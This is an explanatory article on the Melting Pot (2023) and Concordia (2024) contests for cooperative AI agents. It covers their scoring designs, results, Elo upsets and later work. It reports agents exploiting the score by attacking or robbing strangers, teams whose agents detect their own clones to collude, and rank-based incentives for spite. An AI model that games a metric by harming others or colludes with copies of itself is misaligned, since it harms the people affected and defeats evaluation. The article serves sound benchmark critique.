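If the focal agents instead eliminate the stranger at the start, destroying 10 walls in the process, and split the remaining 80, each earns 400. The focal per-capita return rises by a third, while total welfare falls from 900 to 800. If the worst baseline earns 100 and the best earns 300, the attack raises the team's score in this scenario from 1.0 to 1.5.

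Total welfare falls here only because the agents broke walls. If they had broken none, they would have earned 450 each and the total would have stayed at 900, even though one player had lost everything. Scoring agents on the sum of all returns would therefore have removed the reward for destructive attacks, but it would not have penalised robbery that broke no walls.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, according to Qin and colleagues, two cooperators get 3 points each, but when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A focal agent that defects on a cooperative stranger therefore gets 2 more points than it would by cooperating, but lowers the pair's total from 6 to 5.

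### What the critics and the organisers say

The contest's scenarios did not guarantee that agents would have to cooperate to attain a high per-capita return, although the Cooperative AI Foundation had written beforehand that they would. Trivedi and colleagues chose scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare, but this did not rule out an agent doing equally well, or better, by harming others. The results showed that this was often possible. Teams with high focal returns often left the background agents with low ones, and the problem was worst among hand-written entries.

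The organisers had reason to expect a gap between the two measures. In 2021 Leibo and colleagues proposed the background agents' return as a secondary measure and tested it. Agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward generally left strangers better off, but on average they scored lower on the main measure than selfish agents did. Agapiou and colleagues argued against using everyone's total return as the main score because the total is always zero in games of pure conflict. That is a good reason for the full suite of more than 50 substrates, but none of the contest's four games was a game of pure conflict.

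Trivedi and colleagues accept the criticism. They had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not planned for hand-written ones. In hindsight, they write, several measures of social welfare would have protected better against antisocial play. The contest still served an overarching goal listed in the NeurIPS programme, which was to assess how current definitions of cooperative intelligence affect the solutions people build. The winning entry clearly showed what people may build when the definition is turned into a score that counts only one side's rewards.

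Averaging scores across games also let the top two teams place highly by excelling in a few games, even though they did very badly in others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known test of cooperation, the winning team's agents preferred to collect red tokens, which represent defection. The team ranked last in that game among the eight entries the organisers profiled. The organisers now think they should have ranked teams on each game separately.

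The held-out scenarios were also less new to contestants than their name suggests. Trivedi and colleagues concede that these scenarios may have been more similar to the public ones than they had anticipated, and they recommend more varied tests. The similarity was partly deliberate, because they had drawn both sets from the same classes of scenario. Contestants also received scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios during the ten-day practice phase and could adjust their agents in response. For those 12, the final measured performance on tests that teams had already tuned against, although they could not inspect the background agents.

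Simple games make it easier to write agents by hand. Each type of object in these games has a fixed appearance, so a program can identify it from the colour of a few pixels. A team called monkey_king did this and then wrote rules for each game, so its agents did not have to learn to recognise objects. AIcrowd had asked for creative uses of multi-agent reinforcement learning, but the contest rules did not restrict how contestants produced their agents. Trivedi and colleagues say that trained agents might have had the advantage if the games had been more complex. This is plausible, but the contest did not test it. More complex games would also not remove the incentive to favour teammates, because trained agents can learn to do this if the score rewards it.

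The hardest objection to answer is that success against scripted players may not carry over to people or deployed systems. The puppet bots followed "if this happens, do that" scripts, and the quality checks showed only that bots behaved as their designers intended. No humans played in the tests. Agapiou and colleagues agree that researchers should still measure the social effects of AI in the real world, and present Melting Pot as a way to consider those effects earlier. They suggest that harm to background agents may indicate how an agent would affect people, but the contest's ranking did not take that harm into account.

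### Did high scorers have better social skills?

Tešić and colleagues reanalysed the final results. The organisers had labelled each held-out scenario with the demands it makes on an agent, using a list of 16 that included reciprocity, forgiveness and following a convention. The researchers removed duplicates and demands that were not associated with lower scores, which left seven.

For each submission, the analysis estimated the probability θ that it had the ability to meet each demand, and a base rate ρ for its success where a demand was absent. The predicted score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the product of seven factors, one per demand. Each factor is θ if the scenario makes that demand and ρ if it does not. For example, if ρ is 0.95 and θ for reciprocity is 0.5, the predicted score is 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70 in a scenario with none of the demands and 0.95⁶ × 0.5 ≈ 0.37 in one that requires only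 reciprocity.

High-scoring submissions had clearly higher base rates, meaning they did especially well in scenarios that required no prosocial ability. Some lower-scoring submissions were better than some high-scoring ones at reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with prosocial newcomers. The pattern also held for several trained agents, so hand-coding alone does not explain it. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the high-scoring submissions plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

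This supports what the videos and the background agents' losses suggest, but it is weaker evidence than either. Some demands appeared in only a few scenarios, and the model predicted scores poorly for several submissions. The model also did not account for which game a scenario belonged to, so a team could get a high base rate just by being very good at one game with few labelled demands. In the contest report's earlier analysis, which did include the games, the winners rated highly in visitor scenarios and in those that required flexibility or defence. All five researchers behind the reanalysis also co-wrote the contest report, so they were criticising their own work and the reanalysis is not an outside check.

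### Work on Melting Pot since the contest

In their 2024 report, Trivedi and colleagues called Melting Pot an unsolved problem, with plenty of room for higher scores in the vast majority of scenarios. Some later work still tests agents with unfamiliar partners. *Bidirectional Distillation* (2025) did so with background populations in five Melting Pot tasks. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) introduced a method for working with new partners when agents see only part of their environment. The method had the highest average performance across three test environments, including one Melting Pot game.

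Other researchers have used the games for different purposes. *CoDreamer* (2024) studied communication between agents in four of the games and left out the scenarios with strangers. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) used Clean Up and two other games to test whether computer-game characters keep a consistent personality. Both papers cover only a few games, so they do not show how far scores have risen across the whole suite.

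## The 2024 Concordia Contest for language-model agents

Many of the Melting Pot Contest's organisers ran a successor, the Concordia Contest, at NeurIPS 2024, again with funding from the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind. Contestants built language-model agents that, unlike the 2023 agents, could talk, make promises and try to persuade one another.

### How Concordia works

Concordia is a Google DeepMind software library for simulating social situations in text. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues modelled it on tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which players say what their characters try to do and a game master decides what happens (*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, 2023).

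In the contest, a language model acted as game master. Each agent read a description of what its character could observe and replied with what the character attempted, such as "Alex makes breakfast". The game master decided whether the attempt succeeded, resolved any conflict with other characters' attempts, and described the result to the characters who could see it. It also tracked quantities that mattered to the experiment. If money was one of them, the game master could stop a character from paying more than she had.

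An agent consists of a language model and code that stores the character's experiences, retrieves the relevant ones and puts them into the model's prompt. Vezhnevets and colleagues based the design on three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this?

The contest had five families of scenarios:

- **Reality Show:** contestants discuss strategy, then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt.
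- **Pub Coordination:** friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, although a pub may have closed unexpectedly.
- **Haggling:** fruit merchants bargain over prices for several rounds.
- **Labor Collective Action:** workers facing wage cuts decide whether to strike or keep working.
- **State Formation:** the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own villagers on side.

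A round of the strike scenario might go like this. The game master tells the workers that the boss has cut their pay, and a labour organiser urges them to walk out. The workers talk it over, then each agent states whether its character strikes or works. The game master determines the consequences, and the next day begins.

As an invented example, suppose five workers each earn 2 coins a day, and their boss will raise the wage to 5 coins from the next day if at least three of them strike. A striker earns nothing that day. If exactly two others strike, a worker who joins them loses 2 coins that day and gains 3 on every later day. If three or four others strike, she gets the raise anyway and is 2 coins better off working. If fewer than two others strike, joining them only costs her 2 coins. She has a selfish reason to strike only when her choice decides the outcome, but she always benefits from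 persuading enough others to strike.

### One small model for everyone

Contestants wrote only the code around the language model. Every agent used Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the organisers limited how often an agent could query it at each step. Chandler Smith and colleagues, in their report on the contest, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, give two main reasons for these rules: richer teams could not gain an advantage by paying for a stronger model, and differences in score would reflect the design of the agents. They compared Gemma 2 with other models, including Llama and Mistral models, and chose it because it performed best for its price.

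The code could keep a memory, do arithmetic or rule out illogical actions. One team's agent used a Python function to calculate the value of each option. Another, the loss-aversion agent, gave every action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the one with the lowest expected loss.

### Two descriptions of the score

Smith and colleagues describe the scoring in two ways. In their formal protocol, an agent's score depends on the proportion of players in the scenario who cooperate. They could count cooperators because they had designed each scenario around cooperative and non-cooperative choices, such as striking and working. Counting also let them avoid comparing how much an outcome is worth to different characters.

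The appendix describes a different procedure, in which a language model gave each agent a reward based on what had happened in the game, and the organisers derived the cooperation score from these individual returns. This matches the call for entries, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024*, which announced a ranking by average returns. The appendix is probably the more accurate account of what the organisers computed.

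The two measures agree if, as the organisers intended, an agent can do well for itself only by cooperating. They can disagree in the strike example. If the other four workers strike, the fifth can join them and earn nothing that day, or work, earn 2 coins and still get the raise. Joining them raises the share of workers cooperating from four in five to all five, so it gives her a higher score on the first measure but a lower score on the second. Playing for several days may reduce the temptation to work, since colleagues who notice a strike-breaker may stop striking themselves.

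Smith and colleagues also made deliberate exceptions to their rule that scenarios should reward cooperation. Some test scenarios included uncooperative background players to check whether agents could protect themselves. The organisers acknowledge that the tests offered several opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour. They even defined negotiation, one of the tested skills, as achieving the best possible outcome for oneself through communication.

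### Which lessons of 2023 the organisers applied

Trivedi and colleagues had written that the lessons of the Melting Pot Contest would apply directly to its successor. The table compares the two designs.

| | Melting Pot, 2023 | Concordia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What teams built | Trained networks or hand-written rules | Code around a fixed language model |
| Entry | Separate agents for each game | One agent for every scenario |
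| Communication | Only through visible moves | Conversation |
| Game worlds | 4 | 5 |
| Held-out scenarios | 51 | 14 |
| Practice scores on held-out scenarios | Yes, on 12 | No |
| Unfamiliar partners | The organisers' bots | The organisers' agents, then rival finalists |
| Main ranking | Average normalised return | Elo rating |
| Participants | Over 600 | 197 |
| Teams in the final evaluation | 23 | 25 |

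The organisers did most to address the problem of hand-written rules. In 2024 a single agent had to handle all five families, in varying places and times, while playing characters whose life histories its designers had not seen. Two teams still built agents to recognise copies of themselves. Secret AIgent included a "clone-detection mechanism" so that identical agents would cooperate, and Sherlock looked for potential colluders and changed its strategy if it found any. They came 20th and 23rd of 26 in the first round. The tactic that won in 2023 therefore did not lead to a high ranking, but the rankings do not show whether the agents failed to recognise their copies or gained nothing from doing so.

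The organisers only partly addressed the problem of teams winning by doing well in only a few games. They again published one overall ranking instead of one for each game, but it used Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses, so a huge margin in one scenario counted for no more than a narrow one. The tests had more varied settings but came from the same five families that contestants had practised on.

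The advice to use several measures of social welfare had the least effect. Smith and colleagues published several alternative rankings, but these combine the same scores in different ways, and none separately measures how the other players fared. Their results therefore cannot show whether high-scoring agents left their partners worse off, as many did in 2023.

### Results

The 197 participants made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation. The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest score theoretically possible in a scenario, to 1, the highest. This is not comparable with the 2023 scores, where 1 meant matching the best baseline. Averages varied widely between scenarios, and in one the agents came close to 90% of the maximum.

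Before the contest, the organisers labelled each family with the skills they thought it required. Scores were 10–20 percentage points lower where agents needed persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, which includes enforcing norms. The best agents differed most from the baseline in persuasion, and the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

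Smith and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the contest tested cooperation as intended, but the labels are too closely tied to particular games to establish this. Every family except Haggling carries the persuasion label, so comparing scenarios with and without persuasion largely means comparing the other four families with Haggling. Only Pub Coordination carries the coordination label, and agents might have done badly there for another reason, such as losing track of which pubs were open.

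Agents commonly got distracted from their task, and contestants reported that agents' actions often did not match what they had said. In one haggling game, a merchant called Maeve Parsnipvale said she had paid two coins apiece for some bruised apples, but offered them for one and a half, then one and a quarter. If she was telling the truth, she was offering to sell at a loss. The organisers used a language model to summarise her behaviour, and the summary praised her "adaptability, patience, and cooperative intent".

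The Cooperative AI Foundation reported in *Concordia Contest* (2025) that 15 entries beat its best baseline. Smith and colleagues found only five that were significantly better than their baseline, a ready-made agent called the rational agent. Both counts can be right because the first includes entries with very small leads. The rational agent came 16th in the first round, and the entry just above it led by only 3 rating points, 1480 to 1477. Smith and colleagues used a statistical model to identify the entries whose scores were so much higher that chance was an unlikely explanation. For the other ten, the lead may have been luck.

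### Elo ratings and the upset in the final

Elo is the rating system best known from chess. If two players have ratings *A* and *B*, the first player's expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each have an expected win rate of 50%, and a player with a 100-point lead has one of 64%. After a game, each rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected result, so beating a stronger opponent earns more points than beating a weaker one. The organisers published the ratings but not the formula, so the win rates below assume the standard chess scale.

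The five highest-rated entries went on to a final against one another and the rational agent.

| Agent | First round | Final |
|---|---|---|
| cgcal (Taehun Cha, Korea University) | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |
| MegaMind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |

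In the first round, MegaMind led Cha's agent by 24 points, which implies that it would win 53% of their comparisons. In the final, it trailed by 128 points, which implies a win rate of 32%. Its implied win rate against the rational agent fell from 65% to 46%.

Some of the fall in MegaMind's rating reflects stronger opposition. Ratings average 1500 in both rounds, so a good agent's rating drops when the weak entries leave. If the finalists had kept their first-round rating gaps, the rational agent would have scored about 1421 in the final and MegaMind about 1532, which is about 100 points higher than MegaMind's actual score.

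The five finalists were so close in the first round that their order meant little. Only 26 points separated first from fifth, which implies that first would beat fifth 54% of the time. The change of opponents may also have contributed to the upset. MegaMind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter the players it met, and this may have worked better against the organisers' background agents than against other contestants' entries. Cha's agent looked for common ground between the other players while also considering its own expected profit. The organisers did not test whether these designs caused the upset.

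Cha's victory in the final is secure, since his agent also came first under all three voting rules that Smith and colleagues tried. MegaMind's last place is less secure, because under those rules it came fourth and the rational agent came last. One of the rules, Copeland's method, gives an agent a point for each opponent it beats more often than not, and MegaMind beat the baseline by that count.

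The choice of rule mattered even more for who reached the final. Under Ranked Pairs, which starts from the most decisive head-to-head results, Cha's agent would have come eighth in the first round and missed the final.

### How far the results reach

The low average score is evidence about only one small model from 2024, Gemma 2. The model sometimes failed to produce any relevant output, so an agent could score badly regardless of how its designer meant it to cooperate. Using one model made the comparison between designs fairer, but it prevented the contest from showing which designs would help a stronger model. A persuasion routine that made up for Gemma's weaknesses might be useless to a model that already argues well.

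The 14 held-out scenarios were a small sample of social life and used only text, without gestures, images or tone of voice. The game master and the reward model were language models too, so their mistakes could affect an agent's score.

Several contestants said their agents did much better in development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that teams had tuned their agents too closely to the practice scenarios. If so, the low scores do not show a limit on what language models can do. Contestants also complained in survey responses that the evaluation model had changed during the contest and disrupted their earlier comparisons, which is another possible cause. The organisers did not separate the two effects.

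The Cooperative AI Foundation later said the contest's primary goal was to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation between language models, and that finding out which designs cooperate better was a secondary goal.

### When hurting a rival improves one's rank

In the final, entries played against the rivals they were ranked against, which did not happen in 2023. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, a July 2026 post by Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon University, explains why this can reward spite. Suppose one agent has 100 points and its rival has 102, and the first can give up 1 point to make the rival lose 5. Doing so lowers both scores but puts the first agent ahead by 99 to 97, so it will accept if it cares about its rank but decline if it cares only about its points.

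In the Melting Pot Contest, a team would have gained nothing by hurting a stranger without taking anything from it. The first round in 2024 was similar because the organisers supplied the unfamiliar partners, and such spite could help a team only in the 2024 final.

Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants at random into two groups. Each entry plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so no one can rise by harming an opponent. The ranking would be less reliable, because each entry would face fewer opponents. If 40 entrants were split equally, each would face 20 instead of 39. Outsiders might also defeat the purpose of the split by running every published entry against every other, or by comparing scores across the groups and declaring an overall winner. Organisers could publish only the rankings to prevent score comparisons, but then nobody could tell whether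 the runner-up had been nearly as good as the winner.

He thinks spite matters little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, where players have few ways to hurt an opponent without giving up much themselves. It matters more in complex games and when there are few players. With only two, a player rises in rank whenever the other falls. The Concordia final was both complex and small, with open-ended scenarios and six agents. There is no sign that any finalist acted out of spite, and an agent would have had to recognise its strongest rivals to target them. But one contestant, whose agent manipulated opponents by repeating their stated actions in altered form, described the contest as a "zero-sum competitive environment", the opposite of what the organisers had tried to build.

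Oesterheld's remedy would not have suited such a small final, because five entries would split into groups of two and three. It would work better in a large first round. Organisers could also test each finalist with the same set of outside agents, as in 2023, rather than with the other finalists, though they would learn less about how good agents treat one another.

### Later tests and contests

Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of Concordia in August 2025. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) describe using such software to simulate societies, tell interactive stories and evaluate AI. Other groups have since run their own contests. *MindGames* (2026) reports on a NeurIPS 2025 competition in which language-model agents played several games that required them to work out what others believed and would do. ACL's *GLEE Competition*, held in August 2026 for a NeurIPS workshop, tested bargaining,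 negotiation and persuasion.

As of 9 September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation had not announced a third contest on its blog, although its 2026 funding call invited proposals for new test environments. Researchers have run related tests on newer models, such as the short social dilemmas in *CoopEval* by Tewolde and colleagues, but those lack the villages, pubs and picket lines of Concordia's scenarios. Smith and colleagues released their scenarios and the contestants' agents, so other researchers can rerun the contest with a stronger model. It is still unknown whether Cha's agent would win again, or whether the baseline would catch up once the model needed less help.
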